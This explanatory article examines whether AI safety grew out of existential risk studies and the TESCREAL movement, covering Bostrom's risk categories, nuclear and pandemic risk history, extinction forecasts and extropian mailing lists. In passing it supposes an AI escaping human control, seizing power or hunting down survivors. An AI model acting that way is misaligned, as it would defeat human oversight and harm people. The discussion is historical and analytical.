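# The claim that AI safety grew out of existential risk studies and the TESCREAL movement

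## What the claim says and who makes it

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Since 2023, a group of critics led by the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has argued that the field has disreputable origins. They say it began as a branch of existential risk studies, the academic study of threats to humanity's survival and future. They also say that the founders of existential risk studies were transhumanists, who want people to use technology to outgrow human biology, and that these founders belonged to a larger movement with roots in eugenics, the programme of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres call this movement TESCREAL, after the initials of seven ideologies.

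Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, gives the historical core in two short statements: AI safety "emerged as a subfield of Existential Risk Studies", and that field "directly grew out of the TESCREAL movement". Together with the charge of eugenics, this makes three claims:

1. AI safety began as a branch of existential risk studies.
2. Transhumanists and extropians (an especially optimistic group of transhumanists) founded existential risk studies.
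3. Those groups belong to one movement, TESCREAL, which has its roots in eugenics.

Each of these could be true while the others are false. If physicists worried about nuclear war had founded existential risk studies, AI safety could still have begun there. If transhumanists did found the field, they might still have had little in common with the effective altruists who came years later. But the claim that AI safety descends from eugenics depends on all three.

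### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, which defined it as a risk where an adverse outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and ...". The definition covers extinction and also disasters that leave survivors but permanently prevent humanity from achieving most of its potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if civilisation recovered. Existential risk studies, which most accounts date from the early 2000s, is the field that studies existential risks as one class, so its literature includes asteroids, engineered viruses and AI.

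"AI safety" has two senses, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them. In the narrow sense, it is work meant to keep advanced AI from causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In the broad sense, it is work meant to prevent or reduce any harm caused by AI systems. Testing hiring software for racial bias is AI safety only in the broad sense.

People in the narrow field usually worry about a catastrophe involving superintelligence (also called artificial superintelligence, or ASI), meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a vaguer term for a system with roughly human breadth. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that the companies building AGI have no agreed definition of it. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform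 humans at most economically valuable work".

The seven ideologies in the acronym, in order, are these:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of human nature, for example by ending ageing. Globaia dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s.
- Extropianism is an optimistic form of transhumanism that took shape from the late 1980s around the principles of the philosopher Max More. The name is a play on entropy, the tendency of things to fall into disorder.
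- Singularitarianism is the view that superintelligence is coming, that it can be good, and that people should deliberately bring it about.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is the hope that humans or their successors will merge with machines and spread through the universe. An older Russian Cosmism dates from the nineteenth century.
- Rationalism here means the rationalist community, the movement around the website LessWrong and related blogs that studies how to reason better. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes.
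- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members have paid for malaria nets as well as for AI research.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, commonly on the ground that far more people may live in the future than are alive today.

### How Torres joins the parts

Torres connects the three claims with an argument about motive. In Torres's account, early members of the movement wanted genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which they took to include superintelligence, because these technologies would turn humans into posthumans and carry them into space. They soon realised that the same technologies could kill everyone, through malice or by accident. In a much-discussed *Wired* article of 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed moratoria on whole fields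 of research. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, could not accept this because utopia depended on building the technologies. They set out instead to study the dangers so that they could be overcome. Superintelligence seemed both the surest way to reach utopia and the greatest danger in trying, so Yudkowsky and others began to work on it almost exclusively. "That's how the field of AI safety was born", Torres writes.

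Torres concludes from this history that the ultimate aims of AI safety "as traditionally conceived" are "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres argues that the central problem of AI safety, the alignment problem, is how to make sure that superintelligence does not bring about an existential catastrophe, which is any scenario in which the posthuman utopia never arrives. An "aligned" superintelligence is therefore one that delivers this utopia, in which posthumans have replaced humans.

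Torres's argument depends on its middle step. Bostrom's one-sentence definition mentions neither utopia nor posthumans, and it refers to "potential" without specifying what the potential is. The rest of the 2002 paper supports Torres more, because Bostrom also counts as an existential disaster a future in which humans live on but never develop into posthumans. Still, a researcher can use the term without sharing Bostrom's vision, and almost everyone would consider human extinction a catastrophe. Alignment has plainer definitions too. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) describes it as ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions, a goal that a person with no interest in posthumans could share. Torres's argument therefore establishes at most what the founders wanted, and determining what later researchers want requires evidence about those researchers.

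### How the acronym spread

Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" in 2023. Torres was then curating a series on eugenics for the online magazine Truthdig, its publisher recalled in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. They coined the term partly for convenience. They were writing a paper on why companies wanted to build AGI, and Torres explained in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (June 2023) that the story required "a lot of long, polysyllabic words". Torres listed the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* among the outlets that had already used or looked into the word. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

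The paper appeared in April 2024 in the online journal *First Monday*. Its subtitle is *Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*, and its main target is the race to build AGI. The abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, argues that engineers cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety, as they can a system with a specific application. That argument does not depend on the genealogy, which is there to explain why people pursue AGI anyway. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the values behind much of the pursuit to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It adds that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

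Torres has since stretched the term. *TESCREAL*, a reference entry by Torres, describes a movement that dates back to the early 1990s, has roots in eugenics and Russian Cosmism, and became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), a November newsletter article that Torres calls a desperate plea to journalists, recommends understanding "TESCREAL" as a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley that also indicates its origins. The article also claims that every major AI company in the race to superintelligence emerged directly from the movement. Using one word for both a present outlook and a line of descent creates a difficulty. An executive may hold the outlook without ever having met an extropian, so evidence of the outlook does not establish the descent.

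In the autumn of 2026 the acronym appeared in quite different kinds of publication. Warnings about AI were then in the news, partly because of the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, an essay for the policy site Tech Policy Press, Maréchal (2026) used the acronym to describe a "cult of AI" that threatens democracy, while conceding that the word puts off some colleagues in civil society. In *P(doom)*, published in the student newspaper of Imperial College London, Mathur (2026) presented the seven ideologies as a chronological sequence that shaped AI safety. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Sammons (2026) called TESCREAL a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism".

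The definitions became less precise as the claim spread. Sammons describes effective altruism as a calculation of what will benefit the most people, "particularly future generations", which fits longtermism better than it fits a donor who buys malaria nets. Sammons also acknowledges that most people given the label dispute it.

Academic papers have also taken up parts of the story. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, and interviewed 17, about the role of human-subjects research in their work. They discuss the field's history only briefly, as background. They trace the "intellectual roots" of early alignment work to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk, and cite Gebru and Torres among the critics of the field's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism. But in the same passage they also trace both AI safety and AI ethics to safety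 engineering, technology ethics and the social study of science, and say that both became substantially formal fields in the mid-2010s. Their account therefore supports part of the first claim but complicates the rest.

The spread of this claim is weak evidence that it is true. Maréchal, Mathur and Sammons all credit Gebru and Torres with the term, and Globaia based its guide on the *First Monday* paper. They are repeating one account, and whether it is right depends on the historical record.

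### Torres's own history with the field

Torres used to belong to the movement they now attack. They first came across transhumanism in the mid-2000s and disliked it. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with the writer R. U. Sirius, Torres recalls that their second published paper criticized it. They later changed their mind and, by their own account in *The Media Is Failing Us*, were an active member of the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019, and a 2023 survey ranked them as the sixth most prolific contributor to the literature on existential risk. They wrote an introductory textbook on the subject in 2017 and, with the Cambridge researcher S. J. Beard, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a standard history of existential risk studies.

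Torres is now the field's best-known critic. Torres (2026) reports in *Humor and Dread* on talks with about fifteen academics and activists about founding an anti-TESCREAL institute. Torres has also finished a book on the movement, according to the same piece, but the publisher cannot release it until spring 2028.

Torres spent ten years inside the movement and so knows it better than most critics do, and they say they once held the beliefs they describe. But people who leave a movement often judge it harshly, and a good deal of Torres's work depends on the acronym. The timing matters more than either point. Torres joined seven years after Bostrom's 2002 paper, so they can testify to what members believed in the 2010s, but they write about who founded the field, and why, as a historian whose sources other people can check.

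### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement depends on what "AI safety" refers to. Bostrom and Yudkowsky plainly helped give rise to the narrow field, and the dispute there is over how many others did too. If the term covers all work on preventing harm from AI, anyone making the claim also has to account for safety engineers and ethicists who drew on neither of them. Torres limits the charge of pro-extinctionism to the field "as traditionally conceived", but other people tend to leave out that limit when they repeat the charge.

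The sides also disagree about whether the seven ideologies make up one movement. Gebru and Torres group them because they see overlapping ideas, shared founders and a common descent. Ozy Brennan, in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres too often treats them as a monolith, when an effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI but have no interest in transhumanism. In reply, Torres denies ever having called every effective altruist a TESCREAList.

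A person could accept all three historical claims and still ask whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The critics disagree about how seriously to take warnings of that danger. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, published by the Reactionary Politics Research Network, treats the industry's talk of a rogue AI apocalypse as a cover for reactionary aims, which is a reason to distrust the warnings. Torres takes the danger seriously, and wrote a 2022 article in *The Washington Post* on how AI could accidentally wipe out humanity. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres complains that the companies warn about a misaligned superintelligence but not about an aligned one, which Torres expects would almost certainly end our species as well.

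## The dangers that existential risk studies covered

Decades before anyone used the term "existential risk", scientists were warning that humanity might destroy itself. They usually warned about one danger at a time, and the atomic bomb was the first to get sustained attention.

### Warnings before the field existed

In 1945, researchers in Chicago who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), the founders thought that only public pressure would make politicians act responsibly, and that education was the best way to create it. In 1947 the magazine put a clock on its cover set to seven minutes to midnight, with midnight representing global destruction. After the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon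 in 1949, the editor moved the clock to three minutes to midnight. By 1953, when both superpowers had exploded hydrogen bombs, it stood at two minutes to midnight.

The hydrogen bomb made human extinction a subject for scientists. The geneticist Hermann Muller had shown that radiation causes mutations, and it seemed possible that fallout would spread over the whole planet. In 1955 Muller, Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others signed the Russell-Einstein manifesto, which warned that a war with such bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They thought most people would die slowly of disease rather than in the explosions. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War talking to each other. Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with background work for the 1963 test ban, the 1968 Non-Proliferation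 Treaty and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

Other scientists worried about the environment. The marine biologist Rachel Carson wrote in *Silent Spring* (1962) that environmental contamination had become the central problem of the age, along with the possible extinction of mankind in a nuclear war. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes two of the earliest books on the collapse of civilisation, by William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, as "dripping with racial prejudice".

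The idea of nuclear winter came later and drew partly on research into the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight. Smoke from burning cities might have a similar effect. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model of this effect in the journal *Science*, and one of them, Richard Turco, named it nuclear winter. Sagan had already told readers of *Parade*, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers, that there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". Mikhail Gorbachev later told Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation.

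Many of these scientists wanted much stronger public control of dangerous technology. Einstein thought that only a supranational body should have nuclear weapons. None of these campaigns aimed to build a posthuman future. Beard and Bronson credit scientists and philosophers working during and just after the Second World War with "the true foundation of the study of existential risk". Beard and Torres begin the unified field with Bostrom's 2002 paper, though they also name the philosopher John Leslie and the cosmologist Martin Rees as founders. The two histories, both co-written by S. J. Beard, are compatible, because the earlier scientists studied the dangers and Bostrom later gave the study a common name and definition. But the claim that transhumanists founded the field works only if the field begins with Bostrom's paper.

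### Treating the dangers as one class

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) and Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) had already surveyed the full range of ways the world might end. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) added a way of grouping dangers by their outcome, whatever their cause.

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is a personal risk that the owner can endure. Genocide is local but terminal for the people it destroys, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom counted even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable. He treated existential risks separately because people have learned to deal with epidemics,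 wars and earthquakes by trial and error, which cannot work against a disaster that nobody survives.

He then divided existential disasters into four kinds:

- A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out all intelligent life from Earth. An all-out nuclear war might be one.
- A crunch leaves people alive but permanently prevents them from becoming posthuman. Civilisation might collapse, for instance, and the survivors might never rebuild it because their ancestors had already used up the coal, oil and ores that were easy to reach.
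- A shriek is a future in which posthumans do appear but realise only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In one of Bostrom's examples, a human mind running on a computer improves itself, seizes power and stops anyone else from following.
- A whimper is a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses almost everything of value. A race to colonise space might favour whoever spent every resource on sending out more colonists, until they had given up whatever else they cared about.

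Of Bostrom's categories, only bangs are defined without reference to posthumans. The others cover a mixture of outcomes. Someone with no interest in transhumanism would still regard permanent stone-age poverty as a disaster, but might not object to "technological arrest", a crunch in which the posthuman world proves too hard to build. Bostrom's crunches also include "dysgenic" pressures, a supposed decline in intelligence that he thought too slow to matter. The distinction matters less to the paper because Bostrom considered crunches much less probable than bangs.

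Bostrom listed eleven bangs, roughly from most to least likely. The first was the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and the second was nuclear war. The third was that the world is a computer simulation and whoever runs it will switch it off. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus, though a flawed superintelligence also appeared among the shrieks. He offered the order as a basis for discussion. Bostrom explained in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that the work began as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, which may help explain why he put nanotechnology first. He thought it misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

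Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, compiled a similarly broad list of dangers in *Our Final Century* (2003), but he presented it as a scientist's warning, much as Sagan might have done. The book covered biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI and accidents in high-energy physics, and gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value, but they grant that it drew attention to the subject.

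The two routes met in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković and for which Rees wrote the foreword. It came out of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom had founded in 2005, and included disasters that most people would survive. Its three main sections covered risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. AI did not dominate the field's public message at this point. In EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom named nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social or economic collapse as the most likely catastrophes in the near to medium term.

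### Four dangers besides AI

In 2002, Bostrom described an engineered pandemic in which a tyrant, a terrorist or a lunatic used advances in genetics to make a virus that was both deadly and slow to cause symptoms. Infected people would spread it as they travelled. By the time doctors recognised the disease, it would be everywhere, and vaccines might come too late. As evidence that this was more than fiction, Bostrom cited Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The strain did not affect humans, but the researchers published their work openly, and Bostrom did not see how anyone could keep such knowledge contained.

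It is much easier to see how an engineered virus could kill a great many people than how it could wipe out humanity, since it would have to reach every isolated community and leave too few survivors to recover. Recent evidence is mainly about how easily someone could start an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had expected one critical capability to arrive only after 2030, but it arrived in early 2025.

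The dangers of AI and biology have since become hard to separate. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* assessed 17 global threats to health and judged that only two had "extinction potential" this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists them as malicious AI, including its use to create new bioweapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The commission considered both improbable. It put natural pandemics in a lower group and left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the normal molecules of life, because nobody has made any yet and it is too early to quantify the danger.

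The danger at the top of Bostrom's list was a deliberate attack with nanotechnology. It depended on machines the size of bacteria that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If the machines could feed on dirt or plants, they would multiply until they had consumed the living world, poisoned it, or blocked out the sun. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the accidental version famous in the 1980s as "grey goo". Bostrom ranked the accident well below the attack because designers could easily guard against it, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. An attacker would leave out the safeguards, and a destructive machine seemed easier to build than a worldwide defence against one. Bostrom also feared an arms race in which each side had good reason to strike first.

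Drexler later backed away from the accident scenario. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, because a fixed factory could make the products more efficiently. They also argued that a machine able to live and multiply in the wild would be hard to design and useless to a manufacturer. They still considered deliberate weapons a serious danger, which brought Drexler close to the position Bostrom had taken two years earlier. The larger problem with both scenarios is that the technology has not arrived. Beard and Torres thought it unlikely to arrive within a few decades, and the *Lancet* commission's list of 17 threats does not include nanotechnology. It is now discussed mostly as one of the tools that a hostile AI might use.

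Nuclear war has the longest scientific record of these dangers, and researchers can study each step from explosion to famine separately. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. The largest fires become firestorms, whose heat lifts soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years, temperatures fall, and harvests fail even in countries that were not bombed. In this account, most of the victims starve. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

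Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would get there than earlier studies had assumed, too little to cause a nuclear winter. The amount depends on how much there is to burn in a modern city and how fiercely it burns, which nobody can test by experiment. A famine would also not necessarily cause extinction. Bostrom thought in 2002 that a war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, and even by Xia's estimates billions of people would survive the larger war. Bostrom worried about that larger war partly because civilisation might collapse afterwards, leaving survivors in stone-age conditions who might or might not be harder to wipe out than any other species.

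Supereruptions, which release at least a thousand billion tonnes of material, threaten people in much the same way, but with sulphur instead of soot. Sulphur gas forms droplets in the stratosphere that reflect sunlight, and crops fail in the cold. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues calculated in 2018 that a supereruption happens about every 17,000 years, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000, or a chance of roughly 0.6% per century. This is much more often than geologists had previously believed. But humans survived the eruption of Toba in Sumatra some 74,000 years ago, one of the largest known, so the chance of extinction must be much smaller than the chance of an eruption. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his list because they were too unlikely to wipe out humanity, and the *Lancet* commission discounted them because a supereruption is so improbable this century.

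These judgements rest on a general argument that the worst dangers are man-made. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, but have no such record with new technologies. Bostrom used this argument but saw a weakness in it. Even if most planets with life suffered a fatal disaster, the surviving observers would all be on planets that had escaped one, so they could infer little about their safety from having survived.

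### When AI moved to the top of the list

Members of the field have tried several times to quantify these dangers. Their estimates are best read as a record of what particular people believed at the time, since none of them comes from counting past cases.

In an informal questionnaire, participants in a conference at Oxford in July 2008 guessed the chance that various dangers would kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers and advises readers to treat the results with caution. It leaves out blank answers, though some participants may have meant them as zeros.

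In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reviewed the evidence on each danger and gave his own best guess of its probability, without polling anyone. His estimates cover the period to 2120 and are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was the most elaborate attempt to forecast these dangers. For four months, 169 people made forecasts, explained their reasons and argued in teams. About half were specialists and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two away. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward the forecasters, so the organisers paid people partly for predicting what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the organisers counted a population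 below 5,000 as extinction. They asked about pathogens only in a survey afterwards, because their funders feared that the discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

| Danger | Oxford survey, 2008: extinction by 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | no separate figure | no separate figure |
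| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All dangers together | 19% | 17% | 1% |

On these figures, AI rose from fourth place in Bostrom's 2002 list to a tie for first with nanotechnology weapons in 2008. By 2020, Ord ranked it first on its own, three times as likely as the next danger he named. The superforecasters of 2022 also put AI first, but they gave lower figures than Ord for every danger, only slightly lower for nuclear war but far lower for AI and engineered pandemics. The specialists gave AI 3%. AI was on the field's list from the start, but it took sole first place only some time between 2008 and 2020.

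AI ranks first only when the question is about extinction. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and AI about 2%. They thought a catastrophe on that scale was 80 times as likely as extinction for engineered pandemics, more than 50 times as likely for nuclear war, and less than six times as likely for AI. The 2008 survey shows the same pattern more starkly, since the median chance that AI would kill a billion people was 5%, the same as the chance that it would kill everyone. Presumably many respondents thought a hostile superintelligence would hunt down survivors, which a virus or soot from a nuclear war would not do.

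Beard and Torres say that many effective altruists who cared about the long-term future chose AI because few people were working on it and the problem seemed tractable, not necessarily because they thought it was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. The tournament results give this some support. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, even though the superforecasters thought the danger was very remote.

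These estimates may depend on who was asked and how the question was worded. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. A critic could say that the experts' higher figures reflect the movement's beliefs. But the experts also gave nuclear war a higher chance of causing extinction than the superforecasters did. Their figure of 0.55% was more than five times Ord's for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, so they were not simply repeating the best-known book from within the movement. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants,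 but had no measurement of it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. People strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more when they were less likely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong.

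By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' short-term accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were about the long term.

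This weakens the superforecasters' low figure for AI more than it supports the specialists' higher one. Many of the sceptics had argued that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time to do any harm. When the institute told superforecasters in a later survey to assume human-level AI by 2070, they raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%. That assumption looks much more plausible now than in 2022, so 1% is probably closer to what they would say today.

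More recent surveys have not produced a firmer number. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that AI experts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047 but not to be able to automate all human labour until 2116. Experts who gave answers nearly seventy years apart to two such similar questions have probably not thought hard about extinction either.

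### Three waves, and an objection to lists

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three "waves", each a set of ideas and methods. They warn against treating the waves as social groups, because many researchers moved from one to another and the older approaches continued alongside the newer ones.

The first wave of existential risk studies began with Bostrom's paper. It combined transhumanism with a form of utilitarianism that values the future largely for the enormous number of people who might live in it. Beard and Torres think this held the field back, because few people share either commitment and many would find the project absurd if it depended on those commitments.

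Effective altruism brought the second wave after 2009, along with a lot of money and many new researchers. These researchers compared causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one was, and relied on expected value, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord redefined existential risk in those terms, as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Beard and Torres write that effective altruism had no prior commitment to transhumanism, though it embraced most of the first wave's researchers. Torres now presents the two as parts of a single movement, but in their joint history Beard and Torres treat them as distinct sets of ideas with an overlapping membership.

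A third wave began around 2014, through contact with environmental science, disaster studies and public policy. Its researchers disagree with each other about ethics and mostly don't rely on a vision of the far future. The philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, for instance, argued that extinction would be bad because it would harm the people who went through it, not because it would prevent future lives. She also complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline, to "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion, overfishing and the loss of fresh water.

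That complaint is part of a broader criticism of what Beard and Torres call the "etiological approach", which means sorting dangers by their causes and studying each one alone. Bostrom defined existential risk by its outcome, but in their research he and his colleagues returned to the method of the nuclear winter scientists, who traced the chain of events from a trigger to a catastrophe and looked for a link to break. Beard and Torres concede that this gave the young field a clear programme, but they argue that it works only where a few simple chains lead to disaster. Societies are more complex than that, and one weakened by hunger or political conflict may collapse after a shock that a healthier one would have survived.

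Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, three scholars of disaster law and policy, proposed an alternative that separates a hazard from a society's vulnerability to it and from the exposure that connects the two. In a supereruption, the hazard is the volcano, the exposure is the dimmed sunlight, and the vulnerability is an agriculture that fails without the sun. Nobody can stop the volcano, but people can store food or learn to grow it with less light. A researcher who studied only volcanoes might miss that the same preparations would also help after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike. Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge extended the idea in 2018 by asking which systems humanity depends on, how a failure could spread around the world, and why people might fail to prevent it.

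The objection applies to AI as much as to volcanoes. Beard and Torres note that the earlier waves concentrated on the most dramatic possibility, an artificial general intelligence that escapes human control, and that researchers turned to "medium-term" risks, such as people using AI maliciously, only later. The same problem makes the probability tables harder to interpret. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a virus, and the outbreak set off a war between nuclear powers, the deaths could be counted under AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

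## The transhumanists and extropians behind the first existential risk institutes

The scientists who warned about nuclear war worked through manifestos, magazines and diplomatic conferences, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky started out in a few mailing lists and small societies whose members discussed living forever, copying their minds onto computers and settling the galaxy. Many of those discussions are still in public archives, with names and dates, and they are the best evidence critics have for saying that transhumanists founded existential risk studies.

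### The Extropians

Max More moved from Oxford to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate in philosophy. He had already helped set up Europe's first cryonics organisation, which stores the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. The first issue of the magazine *Extropy* appeared in 1988, subtitled "Vaccine for Future Shock". The magazine brought together people interested in AI, nanotechnology, life extension and mind uploading. More and Tom Bell later founded the Extropy Institute as a centre for this group. In his principles, More advocated rational thinking and practical optimism about technology. The institute closed in 2006, when its board announced that its mission was "essentially completed".

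The institute's mailing list matters more to the history of AI safety than its magazine does. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent Extropians. Its author read through the archive and was constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk the members had already covered in 1996. Taking part did not commit anyone to More's principles. Minsky had been a leading AI researcher for more than thirty years before the list existed.

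Yudkowsky was on the list by the age of 17. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine to say that technologies for enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful. Other members had talked about contacting this person, but none had. Yudkowsky complained that "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people".

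For two weeks in September 1998, the members debated the Singularity, the idea that minds smarter than ours will create still smarter ones, making the future impossible to predict. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularized the idea. Hal Finney, a programmer, examined the common comparison between a human facing a posthuman and an insect facing a human. If the comparison held, trying to foresee what a superintelligence would do was hopeless. AI safety researchers still ask a version of the question of whether we can foresee this, though the Extropians mostly asked it out of curiosity.

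Yudkowsky wanted less talk than there was on the Extropians mailing list, so in April 1999 he started one for "Singularitarians". In *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called the Extropians list "as much as anything, the original parent of this list". Members were to help each other bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He vetted every applicant, though he admitted he would probably relax his standards for any mildly interested millionaire. He also banned most discussion of ethics, including whether a given future was desirable in principle, and told people to take those questions back to the Extropians.

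That charter is strong evidence that AI safety has extropian roots. Its author acknowledged the extropian influence himself, and he went on to found the first institute devoted to making superintelligence safe.

### The transhumanist association and its journal

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted a form of transhumanism that academics could take seriously and that did not depend on the libertarian politics common among the Extropians. An early version of the association's declaration warned against losing the benefits of new technology to technophobia and needless prohibitions. It added that it would also be tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology drove intelligent life to extinction.

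The association's journal began in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Under that name it published Bostrom's "Existential Risks" in 2002, the paper that Beard and Torres treat as the start of the field. Critics see this as strong evidence because transhumanists had set up the journal for each other. In the same year the journal published Milan Ćirković's estimate of how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the colonisation of space. Bostrom used that estimate in his next paper on the subject, and Ćirković became his co-editor on *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

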